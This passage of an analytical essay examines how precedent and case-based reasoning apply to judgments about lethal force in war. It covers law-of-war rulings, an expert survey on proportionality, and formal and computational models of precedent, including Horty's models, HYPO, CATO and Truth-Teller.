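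Aquinas held that a just war needs a legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention. A casuist following Aquinas would ask who ordered a drone strike, what the target had done, and whether those who ordered it wanted peace or revenge. He would answer with prudence, Aquinas's term for practical wisdom. The three requirements give him topics to consider, as Jonsen's four topics do for a hospital case, but few settled cases for comparison. Aquinas also wrote that those attacked must deserve it because of some fault. On that view, a retired bomb-maker's past crimes might count in favour of killing him, which modern law does not allow.

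The Israeli Supreme Court had considered the same practice in December 2006, in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. Human rights groups wanted it to forbid targeted killings altogether. Aharon Barak, the court's retired president, wrote that such killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful, and that each must be examined individually. Under his ruling, the army must have strong evidence of the target's identity and activities, arrest him instead if it can do so without too much danger, and keep expected harm to bystanders proportionate. An independent investigation must follow.

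Barak explained the proportionality test much as a casuist would. In his example, soldiers may fire back at a sniper who is shooting at people from his porch, even if they hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the building from the air and kill scores of residents and passers-by. He wrote that the hard cases lie between these two and that each needs meticulous examination.

He took a similar approach to who counts as a target. Driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it counts as taking a direct part in the fighting, but selling them food does not. A civilian who fought once and then gave it up regains his protection, but a member of an armed group who is resting between attacks does not.

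These pairs are good starting points because most people will accept the verdicts. But Barak's sniper on the porch was hypothetical, and the court did not decide whether any actual killing had been lawful. Israel later examined one strike in detail. In July 2002 its air force had dropped a one-tonne bomb on the Gaza house of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and more than a dozen other people, many of them children. In 2011 a government commission found that the harm had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence, and recommended no prosecutions. Its finding concerned the actual deaths, but the legal test depends on how many deaths the planners expected.

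### Two hundred metres

In August 1995 the Croatian army began Operation Storm to take the Krajina region from rebel Serbs. It shelled the town of Knin and three smaller towns, and about 20,000 Serb civilians fled. Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague, which also tried Perišić, accused Gotovina of shelling the towns indiscriminately to drive the civilians out.

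The trial judges had to infer from the craters what the gunners had been aiming at. They decided that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at it, and treated any landing farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and the police commander Mladen Markač to 18.

The tribunal's appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), describes the evidence on accuracy that the trial judges heard. A Dutch artillery expert said that the gun itself could make a shell land up to 55 metres too far or too short, and that wind, temperature and other conditions could each add between 18 and 60 metres. But he was describing a different gun firing from 14.5 kilometres, and the guns firing on Knin were up to 27 kilometres away. The Croatian artillery chief put the error in distance at 70 to 75 metres. A Canadian officer considered landing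 within 400 metres acceptable for a first shot. No witness suggested the trial judges' figure of 200 metres, and the judges did not explain how they reached it. They also applied it to all the towns, though the guns were as much as eight kilometres farther from one town than from another.

The ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) reports that all five appeal judges agreed that this was a mistake but split three to two over what followed from it. The majority held that without a reliable margin of error they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. Some shells had landed very far from any fixed target in Knin, but the majority thought the gunners might have been firing at passing military vehicles. The majority acquitted both men.

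Judge Fausto Pocar complained that the majority had rejected one standard without supplying another. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, quotes him asking whether the right figure was 400 metres, 100 or none. Judge Carmel Agius found the majority's reasoning contradictory. The majority had used a direct hit on a police car as evidence that the Croatians could fire at moving vehicles, and then supposed that the same guns might have missed stationary targets by hundreds of metres. The hit could have been luck, but then it was weak evidence that anyone had aimed at the car.

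The majority was right to reject the 200-metre figure, which was no better explained than Molina's six or seven ducats. Its decision to acquit is harder to assess. The defence calculated that only 13 shells would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin, and the prosecution did not challenge this. But by the prosecution's account, some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any known target, and rejecting the 200-metre figure did not show that those shells were accurate.

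A librarian could easily mistake Gotovina's acquittal for a finding that the shelling was lawful. The judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, and they added in a footnote that they were taking no position on which margins of error would be lawful in particular contexts. An artillery commander can learn from the case that judges may not convict him on an unexplained margin of error, but very little about how close to a hospital he may fire.

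In a rare finding on proportionality, the trial judges had also held that firing at parts of Knin where the Serb leader Milan Martić might have been was disproportionate because of the danger to civilians. The appeal judges criticised this finding for lacking a concrete assessment of the military advantage. They decided they did not need to rule on whether it was correct, so the case, like *Mullenix*, ended without an answer that later judges could use.

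### The Red Cross casebook

The Red Cross publishes *How Does Law Protect in War?*, a large online collection of material on the law of war for teachers and students. Voudouri prepared the Gotovina entry, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, as a student in Geneva under the supervision of Marco Sassòli and Gaetane Cornet. According to a note at the top, some cases in the collection reach solutions that "clearly violate IHL" (international humanitarian law), and the facts in some documents may be unproven. The entry then gives extracts from the judgment and part of Agius's dissent.

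It ends with unanswered questions, including whether each shell must be aimed at a military objective or only the attack as a whole, and whether the reader agrees that the 200-metre figure had to be dropped. This format suits the practice view, since the editors expect readers to argue with the cases and do not claim that every verdict in the collection is sound. A program that treated each verdict as correct would go against the editors' advice.

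Voudouri also omits the footnotes from the extracts, as a casebook editor usually would. The omitted footnotes include the remark about margins of error and the statement that the judges had not ruled on the Martić finding. A student who reads only the extract can see that the finding carried little weight on appeal, but not that its correctness remained open.

### The hospital at Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had sent its coordinates to the American military a few days before.

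The US military published its investigation, more than 3,000 pages with many passages blacked out, in April 2016. The crew had been sent to support Afghan troops against a building held by the Taliban, about 400 metres from the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and an electronic link on the aircraft had failed. After moving away from a suspected missile, they entered the target's coordinates and saw an open field. They then searched for a building matching the description they had been given, and chose the hospital.

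The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, such as reprimands or removal from command, but nobody faced a criminal trial. The general in charge said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Some international lawyers replied that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. MSF asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place.

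The Kunduz investigation is a better entry for a case library than most judgments in that it explains how the mistake happened. Another crew could learn from it to stop when the coordinates and the view through the sensor disagree. Its verdict is less reliable, because officers were judging members of their own military and the victims had no lawyer to question them.

In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that Russia was responsible for the missile that destroyed flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. The judges thought the airliner had probably been mistaken for a military aircraft, but they saw no sign that anyone had taken proper steps to identify it. Like the Kunduz investigation, the ruling supports the lesson that an honest mistake does not excuse a failure to check.

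In the same month, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in an American drone strike in 2012. They argued that Germany should have acted because the Americans used their base at Ramstein to relay signals to drones. The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only where there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It found no such danger, and it did not decide whether the 2012 strike had been lawful.

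### Missing cases

War produces an enormous number of decisions about lethal force, but very few are ever judged. Prosecutors can much more easily prove that someone murdered prisoners than that he launched an attack expecting too many civilian deaths. In October 2025, for example, the International Criminal Court convicted the Darfur militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman of crimes that included murder, rape and torture. Hardly any officer needs a precedent to know that such acts are wrong. Trials are also slow. According to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*, Gotovina's trial began in March 2008, more than twelve years after the shelling at issue.

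The choice of defendants affects the record too. In 1942 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarine crews not to rescue survivors from the ships they sank. The judges at Nuremberg reaffirmed the rule that a commander who cannot rescue survivors may not sink a merchant ship. But Walzer recounts that an American admiral testified that his own submarines generally left enemy survivors in the water if a rescue meant extra risk, and British policy was similar. The judges then declined to base any of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law, and no court tried the Allied commanders. The ruling was fair to Dönitz, and Walzer called it a proper judicial decision, but he pointed out that it left the moral question open.

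Secrecy further reduces the number of judged cases. To judge whether an attack was proportionate, an outsider has to know what advantage the planners expected and how many deaths they predicted, and armies rarely publish either. Even the judges in the Gotovina case had to work with Croatian artillery reports that were sometimes incomplete or written in code.

Lawful restraint is perhaps the largest gap in the record. Investigators open a file when civilians die, but usually not when a soldier shouts into a cellar and a family comes out alive. People know about that family because Richards wrote a memoir. The Past's *War Classics* describes five other examples from Walzer's book in which snipers spared soldiers, including men bathing, lighting a cigarette or enjoying the spring sunshine.

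Researchers can recover some cases of restraint by looking for them. In *Virtuous Leadership in Combat*, Redgwell (2023) examined episodes from Afghanistan in which frontline leaders acted with prudence, justice and compassion under severe stress, sometimes against their orders. He treats these episodes as evidence that military training and experience can strengthen moral agency, which would support the practice view. But he studied a small group of leaders who succeeded, so his study does not show how often others with similar experience failed.

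The missing cases would mislead a user even if every stored verdict were correct. Suppose soldiers shout down a hundred cellars and hear nothing, and five of those cellars hold frightened families. If investigators write reports only about the families the soldiers kill, a reader will think that a silent cellar usually contains civilians. A library made only from successful attacks would suggest the opposite. A soldier could not learn from either collection how likely a silent cellar is to hold civilians.

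### How many civilians for a headquarters?

If war leaves few verdicts, an army could ask experts to supply more. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts would agree, using an experiment with 289 academics from eleven countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) had already described the experiment in detail in Hebrew, in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*.

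Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. In both cases, there was no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who thought it was could then say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible almost regardless of how many it killed, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

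Between 89 and 97 percent of the academics and officers accepted each target as legitimate, compared with 70 to 74 percent of the public. The academics and officers also tended to avoid the two extreme answers, which suggests that they understood the principle. On average, both groups allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as they should if the headquarters matters more. But the numbers they named varied greatly. The table gives the median answer, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

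| Participants | Deaths allowed for the headquarters | Deaths allowed for the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of the academics who named a number for the headquarters would allow 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter would allow 500 or more. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

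The finding about combat experience counts only mildly against the practice view. An infantry officer may have fought for years without deciding whether to bomb a headquarters, so his experience need not have trained this judgment. The samples were also small: only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. And a commander is rarely asked for the highest acceptable number. He usually has an estimate for one attack and must decide whether it is excessive.

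One reply to the experiment is that people can disagree about hard cases and still agree about clear ones. Daniel Statman, one of the researchers, makes part of this point when he says that everyone recognises the intentional killing of civilians as murder. The experiment's results also support the reply. At least three-quarters of the academics and of the officers who named a figure would have allowed an attack on the headquarters expected to kill 20 civilians, and at least three-quarters of each group would have forbidden one expected to kill 600. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* also found, in an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, that experts respond to relevant facts when they judge the proportionality of targeted killings.

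So a library could contain reliable verdicts at both ends of the scale, but it would be least reliable in between, where a commander most needs help. If the attack on the headquarters had been expected to kill 100 civilians, at least half of these academics would have approved it and at least half of the officers would have refused.

The participants had no precedents to compare with the two attacks. Experts who had all studied the same twenty judged strikes might name more similar numbers, but they might also agree on a bad number because it was in the library, much as an arbitrary example in the instructions influenced the judges who sentenced the fictional general. Statman and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree on a mistake.

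In the Israel Democracy Institute article, Amichai Cohen, an Israeli expert on international law, responds to this disagreement by proposing to judge armies mainly by how they decide to attack and how they investigate the harm afterwards. Cases about procedure are easier to judge and reuse. Reviewers can agree that Richards was right to shout and that the crew at Kunduz should have stopped at the empty field, even if they would never agree on a number.

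Walzer pointed out, however, that even after soldiers have taken every reasonable care, the expected deaths may still be too many for the value of the target, and then they must call off the attack. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the experiment, doubts that experts can give commanders practical guidance on such choices and turns to virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. This returns to Aristotle's practically wise person, but when one experienced officer would accept 30 deaths and another 200, it is hard to tell which of them is wise.

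## Can the step from precedent to new case be written as an algorithm?

Even if the academics and officers had all studied the same past strikes and the judgments on them, they would still have needed a way to reason from those cases to the attack on the headquarters. Since the 1980s, researchers in computing and law have tried to describe that step precisely enough for a program to carry out. They have largely succeeded with one part, comparing two cases that somebody has already described in the same terms.

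### HYPO and CATO

A program that compares the bare facts of two cases will miss many of the resemblances that lawyers care about. Levi traced a line of decisions from mislabelled poison to a weak car wheel, which also included cases about a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water. These things have little in common except that each was dangerous in a way its user could not see.

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley addressed this problem in HYPO, a program they presented in 1987. It covered American trade secrets law, under which a company can sue a competitor for misusing its confidential information. HYPO had a library of 33 cases and compared cases on thirteen dimensions. Three were scales running from most favorable to the company to most favorable to its competitor, such as the number of outsiders to whom the company had disclosed the secret. The other ten in practice recorded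 only whether a fact was present, such as whether the competitor had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

HYPO produced an argument in three steps. It cited a precedent for one side, responded for the other side by pointing out differences from the new case and citing opposing precedents, and then replied for the first side. It chose precedents by the dimensions they shared with the new case. A precedent that shared three dimensions ranked above one that shared two only if those two were among the three. Otherwise HYPO ranked neither above the other, because it had no general order of importance for its dimensions.

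In the 1990s Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. It described 148 cases using 26 factors, which are features that a case either has or lacks and that always favour the same side. An analyst read each decision and chose its factors, so the program never handled the facts themselves.

Suppose a competitor deceived a company to get its secret, and the company sued and won. The company had taken security measures, but it had also told some outsiders the secret, and the information was available elsewhere. In the new case, a competitor bribed another company's employee. That company had also taken security measures and told outsiders, but its product could be reverse-engineered. The company's lawyer can cite the precedent because both companies took security measures. The competitor's lawyer can distinguish it because nobody deceived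 the second company and anyone could have taken its product apart. CATO also grouped its factors under broader headings, so the company's lawyer can reply that bribery and deception are both dishonest ways to get a secret.

Prakken points out in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that neither HYPO nor CATO computed a winner. The programs generated the debate that two good lawyers might have, and the user had to decide who won. Both therefore fit the practice view well.

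Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later built one program to find factors in the text of a case and another to predict the winner from those factors. The prediction program did well, but the one that found factors did rather less well. Language models can probably read such texts much better now, but somebody would still have to tell them which factors to look for.

### Horty's two models

HYPO and CATO did not address the question of when precedents leave later judges only one acceptable verdict, which Prakken calls a forced verdict. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, published his first answer in 2011, and Horty (2025) develops it at book length.

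In a precedent, let *W* be the factors that favoured the winning side and *L* the factors that favoured the losing side. In a new case, let *W′* be the factors that favour the side that won the precedent, and *L′* the factors against that side. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".

In the result model, a precedent forces its own outcome on the new case when

*W* ⊆ *W′* and *L′* ⊆ *L*.

For a precedent to decide a new case, the new case must have every factor that favored the winner and no factor favoring the loser that the precedent lacked. The winning side's position is then at least as strong as it was in the precedent, and the losing side's is no stronger. For example, if a soldier may fire at a car speeding at him, he may certainly fire at one speeding at him while a passenger shoots.

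The reason model also uses the reason that the judges gave, *R*, which consists of some or all of the factors in *W*. When judges decide a case for *R*, they rank any set of factors that includes all of *R* above any set drawn only from *L*, the factors on the losing side. A library is inconsistent if it ranks each of two sets of factors above the other. Later judges must choose a verdict and a reason that keep the library consistent, and a verdict is forced if no other would do so.

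Prakken proved that for a consistent library all this comes down to a short test. The precedent forces its outcome when

*R* ⊆ *W′* and *L′* ⊆ *L*.

The only change from the result model is that *R* replaces *W*. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats the result model as a special case, in which judges always give every winning factor as their reason. If a judge gives fewer factors, the precedent determines the outcome of more cases.

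### Three cars at the checkpoint

Suppose a board that reviews checkpoint shootings uses five factors. Three favour a ruling that the soldier was permitted to fire: the car was accelerating (f1), the driver had ignored a warning (f2), and a car bomb had been reported (f3). Two count against it: children were visible in the car (h1), and the soldier could have closed a barrier instead (h2).

The library has one precedent, {f1, f2, f3, h2}. The board ruled that the soldier was permitted to fire, and gave {f1, f3} as its reason. It therefore ranked the acceleration and the bomb report together above the available barrier. If this precedent forces a verdict in a later case, the board must rule that firing was permitted, but no soldier is obliged to shoot.

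The next car accelerates, there is a bomb report, and there is again a barrier, but the driver has not ignored a warning. The factors are {f1, f3, h2}. The result model leaves the verdict open because the precedent had f2, the ignored warning, and this case does not. The board may follow the precedent or distinguish it on that ground.

In the reason model, the board must rule that firing was permitted. Both parts of the precedent's reason, f1 and f3, are present, and the only factor against firing is h2, which the precedent also had. If the board forbade firing, its only possible reason would be {h2}. That would rank {h2} above {f1, f3}, the reverse of the precedent's ranking, and make the library inconsistent.

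The third car has children in it, so its factors are {f1, f3, h1, h2}. Both models leave the case open because the precedent involved no children, so nobody has yet ranked h1 against anything. The board can permit firing because of {f1, f3}, or forbid it because of {h1}. But under the reason model, the board cannot forbid firing because of the barrier alone, since the barrier already ranks below f1 and f3 in the precedent.

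| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| {f1, f2, f3, h2}, the same as the precedent | Firing permitted | Firing permitted |
| {f1, f3, h2}, no ignored warning | Open | Firing permitted |
| {f1, f3, h1, h2}, no ignored warning, children visible | Open | Open |

The limit on reasons matches a familiar view of how judges distinguish cases, developed by Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson. On that view, the precedent lays down the rule that a soldier may fire if the car accelerates and there is a bomb report. Later judges may narrow the rule but not widen it, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in the original case. They may add "unless children are visible" but not "unless there is a barrier", because there was a barrier in the original case. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proved that these two apparently different models of precedent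 are equivalent. He prefers to think of judges as building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, rather than writing and rewriting rules.

### What the missing letter means

The second car's description lacks f2, so we know only that the driver did not ignore a warning. Perhaps the soldier warned him and he began to obey, or perhaps nobody warned him. Many people would think the second shooting harder to justify, because the second driver, unlike the first, may not have had a chance to stop. Under the reason model, the board must still approve it.

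The library's makers could decide that the absence of f2 counts as a factor against firing. Prakken shows that adding such a factor never changes which verdicts are forced in the result model, but can change them in the reason model. It does so at the checkpoint, where the new case now has a factor against firing that the precedent lacked, so the verdict is open again. Horty suggests deciding for each factor separately whether its absence should count for the other side. Rissland and Ashley would count it only where a judge had said so. Neither policy is unreasonable, but the verdict on a killing can depend on which one the makers adopt.

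The reason model also requires the board to agree on its reason. The eleven reviewers all condemned the baker's shooting, but some did so because of the unlit sign and others because the soldier had time to fire at the tyres, so they could not enter a single *R*. They could still record the verdict and every factor they noticed, and use the case as a precedent in the result model, which is weaker but doesn't require a shared reason. The precedent would then force a verdict only in cases that had both the unlit sign and the time to fire at the tyres.

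### A fact with no letter

A fourth car accelerates and ignores a warning, and there is a bomb report and a barrier. This case has the same description as the precedent, {f1, f2, f3, h2}, so under both models the board must rule that firing was permitted.

Now suppose gunmen have opened fire on the road behind the car. The soldier can hear the shots, and the driver is racing to the checkpoint for safety. The library has no symbol for this fact, so the description is still {f1, f2, f3, h2}, both tests give the same results, and the board must still approve the shooting.

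Adding a factor, h3, for a driver who is escaping gunfire solves the problem. The new case then has a factor against firing that the precedent lacked, so both models leave its verdict open. The models therefore handle the gunfire sensibly once a person has noticed that it matters and named it. That person must also check whether the driver in the precedent was escaping gunfire. If the old report mentions no shots, the library will treat the case as one without gunfire, though the investigator may not have asked.

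Even h3 describes the situation a little clumsily, because it treats the gunfire as a separate reason against shooting. The gunfire mainly provides an innocent explanation for the acceleration, which then no longer suggests an attack. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, call such a fact an undercutter, because it cancels the weight of another reason. They also allow for facts that only weaken or strengthen a reason, whereas in the two models above a factor is either present or absent.

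The wording of a factor can matter as much as its existence. When Judge Higginbotham applied *Plumhoff* to Ashtian Barnes, he left out the words showing that the earlier driver had already led the police on a dangerous chase. Barnes shares a factor with that driver if a librarian writes it as "the driver was trying to flee", but not if she writes it as "the driver's flight had already endangered other people". Both descriptions of the earlier case are true, and the choice between them cannot be calculated from the letters.

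Some letters also stand for matters of degree, so somebody has to decide how much a car must speed up before it "accelerates". Prakken discusses models that keep the numbers, using an example from tax law. A court rules that a man has moved his fiscal home abroad after spending 30 months there and earning 60 percent of his income there, and adds that 12 months would have been enough. The next taxpayer spends 24 months abroad and earns 75 percent of his income there. In the result model, his shorter stay leaves the case open. In a reason model that includes the court's remark about 12 months, the precedent requires the same ruling.

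Prakken observes that it is often hard to say at what point on a scale a value starts to favour one side, so he proposes a model in which designers specify only which direction helps which side. This sensible improvement would have let the judges in the Gotovina trial treat a shell as more suspicious the farther it landed from a target, without fixing on 200 metres. But even the direction can be wrong. A faster car usually looks more threatening, yet a bomber may drive up slowly to avoid attention.

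### A million possible cases

Five factors give 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. The checkpoint precedent settles two of them in the result model and four in the reason model.

With 20 factors there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases, and a board that judged one a day would need almost 2,900 years to judge them all. Precedents shorten the work because each one settles many cases. Suppose ten factors favor each side, and a precedent has four for the winner and three for the loser. In the result model, it settles every case that has the same four factors for the winner and none of the seven other factors for the loser. That makes 2⁶ × 2³ = 512 cases, or one in 2,048. If the judges gave only two of the four winning factors as their reason, it settles 2⁸ × 2³ = 2,048 cases, or one in 512. The board would need at least 512 precedents of this second kind to settle every case, and more if any overlapped.

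These totals exaggerate the difficulty, since many combinations will never occur and a few will occur every week. A fairly small library might cover most ordinary nights at a checkpoint, but it would be least likely to cover the strange ones, when a soldier or a board would most want guidance. Adding factors makes the library more accurate but harder to complete. Each new factor doubles the number of possible cases, and if it weighs against firing, as h3 does, no older precedent for firing can decide the cases that contain it.

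### Building norms one decision at a time

Designers of machine ethics have usually either written out a machine's norms in advance, which requires them to foresee every complication, or trained the machine on examples. Alcaraz and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty, say the main drawback of training is that nobody can be sure what norms the machine has learned.

Canavotto and Horty proposed a third approach, modelled on precedent, which *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) describes as hybrid. People decide cases and give reasons, and each decision adds to a ranking that anyone can read. At the checkpoint, a program of this kind could test whether the precedents force a verdict. If they do not, it could refer the case to a reviewer, check that her verdict and reason are consistent with the precedents, and store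 both. Reviewers in different places could add decisions as cases came up, without first agreeing on a complete theory of when killing is justified.

This is probably the most attractive form of the storage view, because the library grows with experience and its reasons can be inspected. But it grows only while reviewers keep deciding the open cases. If they stopped, the program could still apply the old ranking to the cases that ranking settles. For the rest, somebody would have to choose a fallback, such as forbidding fire.

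A recent design for controlling AI agents works in a similar way. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) separates the part of a system that works out which kinds of action are permissible from the part that pursues its goals. A "Moral Advisor" corrects the system case by case, stating which action was wrong, why, and what the system should have done. The advisor has the final authority on moral questions and may be a person, a committee or a written body of norms, so the design leaves open whether people must keep judging. Jahn and colleagues' main example is an imaginary AI therapist. They mention two working prototypes but leave a proper test for later.

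All of these proposals require people to turn moral knowledge into something a program can use. WWTF, a Viennese science fund, describes this as a central open problem and supports a project by Horty and two colleagues on extracting norms from texts such as traffic codes.

### Learning relevance from data

Formal models of precedent can leave the question of relevance to the user. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) defines a precedent as a relevant case that a court has already assessed, but does not require any particular notion of relevance. The user could adopt Horty's comparison of factors or have a program work out from past cases which features matter.

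Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, tried this with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a defendant is 21 or younger, that a program chooses to help separate one outcome from the other. Paulino-Passos and Toni used these questions as the features of their cases. A past case counted as relevant to a new one if the new case had all its features. The program began with a default verdict. A relevant past case with the opposite verdict could override the default, and a more specific case could override that one in turn.

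The case-based method was tested on two datasets. The first held records of 6,172 American defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The method was right about 66 percent of the time, and an ordinary decision tree about 67 percent. The case-based models for this task were at most about a tenth the size of the decision trees, which may make them easier for a person to inspect. The second dataset held 2,000 simulated claims for a welfare benefit, half of them eligible, and both methods got more than 99 percent right.

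The program therefore learned relevance about as well as a standard method did, but only in the sense of finding features that predict an outcome. That outcome was whether a defendant reoffended, which is a fact about later events. Whether a soldier was right to fire is a verdict, and a program trained on such verdicts would learn whatever features predict them. If it had been trained on the decisions of the American judges in the war-crimes experiment, it might well have learned that the defendant's nationality and manner were relevant and that the precedent was not.

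The defendants' records illustrate the same problem. The program was 66.3 percent accurate whether or not race was among the features, so accuracy was no basis for deciding whether to include it. Even if including race had raised accuracy, that would still have been a poor reason to let it count against anyone.

Paulino-Passos and Toni also had cases with identical features but opposite outcomes. They tried keeping all of these cases, removing them, and adopting whichever outcome was more common. The majority rule worked best, averaging 64 percent accuracy on the defendants' records across various settings, compared with 57 percent for removal and 49 percent for keeping everything. Following the majority makes sense for prediction if the exceptions are mostly noise. In a library of moral verdicts, however, two cases with the same features and opposite outcomes may mean that the description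 leaves out something important, such as the gunfire behind the car. A majority can also consist of copied opinions, as it did when casuists repeated one another.

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights of reasons instead. Their program starts with cases for which people have already supplied the correct verdicts. It uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary the weights and keep those that best fit these verdicts, then adds up the weights of the reasons in each new case. Numerical weights can produce a verdict in every case, including those that Horty's models leave open, but this is not always an advantage. No checkpoint precedent involves children, so nothing in the data shows how much h1 should weigh. If the program gave it a weight anyway, that weight would be a guess, and a user who saw only the verdict could not tell.

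### What consistency guarantees

Horty's models provide a valuable guarantee that a consistent library never forces opposite verdicts on the same case, and that a board can always decide a new case without creating a contradiction. Suppose a board excuses a soldier from a favoured regiment and later punishes another soldier whose case has all the same factors for firing and fewer against it. A program could immediately flag this conflict, which people reviewing shootings years apart may easily miss.

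Real libraries will contain contradictions, however. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one defendant wins with a weaker case than another defendant who lost. A third case can then resemble both so closely that one precedent forces a verdict for the plaintiff and the other a verdict for the defendant. The paper's model records which court decided each case and when, because lawyers use the court's rank and the date to settle such conflicts. In the result model, a contradiction affects only the cases that the two precedents govern. In the reason model, as Prakken defines it, a single contradiction forces both verdicts in every case, so the library is useless until somebody repairs it or changes the definition.

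The verdicts can be consistent and still be unsound. Two decisions can contradict each other only if they reach opposite verdicts, so a library in which the board approves every shooting is consistent. The casuists could have extended their permission to kill from self-defence to slander without contradiction, as long as nobody entered a case in which killing was forbidden.

Two boards can also start with the same precedent and build libraries that are each consistent but disagree with each other. In the third checkpoint case, {f1, f3, h1, h2}, precedent allows one board to permit firing because of {f1, f3} and another to forbid it because of {h1}. Suppose a car then arrives with children in it and there is no barrier to close, {f1, f3, h1}. The first board must rule that firing was permitted, and the second that it was forbidden. Both have followed precedent, and there is no mathematical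 reason to prefer either ruling.

Consistency also does not ensure that the vocabulary of factors is sound. If the library's makers added the driver's ethnic group as a factor in favour of firing, every definition and proof would still work. The program would check that the board applied the factor evenly, and would report an inconsistency if a later board gave it less weight than earlier boards had.

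The right decision sometimes contradicts precedent. For example, when the Holy Office condemned killing a man who slaps someone and runs away, it contradicted decades of respected opinion. A program holding those opinions could have listed every one the decree contradicted, but it could not have inferred from them that the decree was right.

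## How have case-based moral reasoning systems performed?

Horty's models show what follows from a library of cases once people have described those cases. Since the 1990s researchers have also built programs that compare moral cases, and tested several of them against the judgments of ethicists, professional boards or ordinary people. Most of these programs deal with lying, engineering, medicine or online comments. Only a few deal with killing, so the results are better evidence about comparing cases in general than about lethal force.

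### Truth-Teller

The program Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, presented it as a step towards a computer model of the casuistry that Jonsen and Toulmin had revived. They meant a procedure described by the medical ethicist Carson Strong, in which the casuist finds a paradigm case for each option and asks which paradigm the new case most resembles. Truth-Teller does only the comparison. The user has to supply both cases, and the program does not recommend an action.

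In one pair of cases, a young lawyer called Victor wonders whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. In the second case, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit.

The program could not read these stories, so someone had to enter each one as a structured description of the people involved, their relationships, what the truth-teller could do and the reasons for each option. McLaren and Ashley had prepared a list of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons, with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. Each reason also had labels for how much was at stake, whether it was altruistic and whether it rested on a principle.

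Truth-Teller first matched reasons across the two cases. It paired the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the rival teams' right to have the age rule enforced, because both came under fairness. It then rated the fairness reason as stronger in Victor's case, since a lawyer owes his client more than a coach owes his opponents. It also listed two points in Terry's favor: he would be setting children an example of honesty, and Victor might own up partly to win goodwill. The output therefore contained one argument that Victor had the stronger case for telling the truth and another that Terry did.

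The program treated one reason as stronger than another if more was at stake, or if it did better on at least one label and worse on none. When the labels conflicted, the program ranked neither above the other, much as HYPO left some precedents unranked.

McLaren and Ashley also compared Victor's case with Josh's, in which a murderer asks Josh where the next victim lives. Truth-Teller classed the two cases as hard to compare because only Josh's decision could lead to someone's death. That is sensible here, but someone's life is at stake in every checkpoint shooting, so the same criterion would not distinguish one shooting from another.

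Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of cases on a scale from 1 to 10. The set also included two comparisons written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The ethicists knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones.

| Average grade | Program (20 texts) | People (2 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 6.3 | 8.2 |
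| Completeness | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Sensitivity to context | 6.1 | 7.8 |

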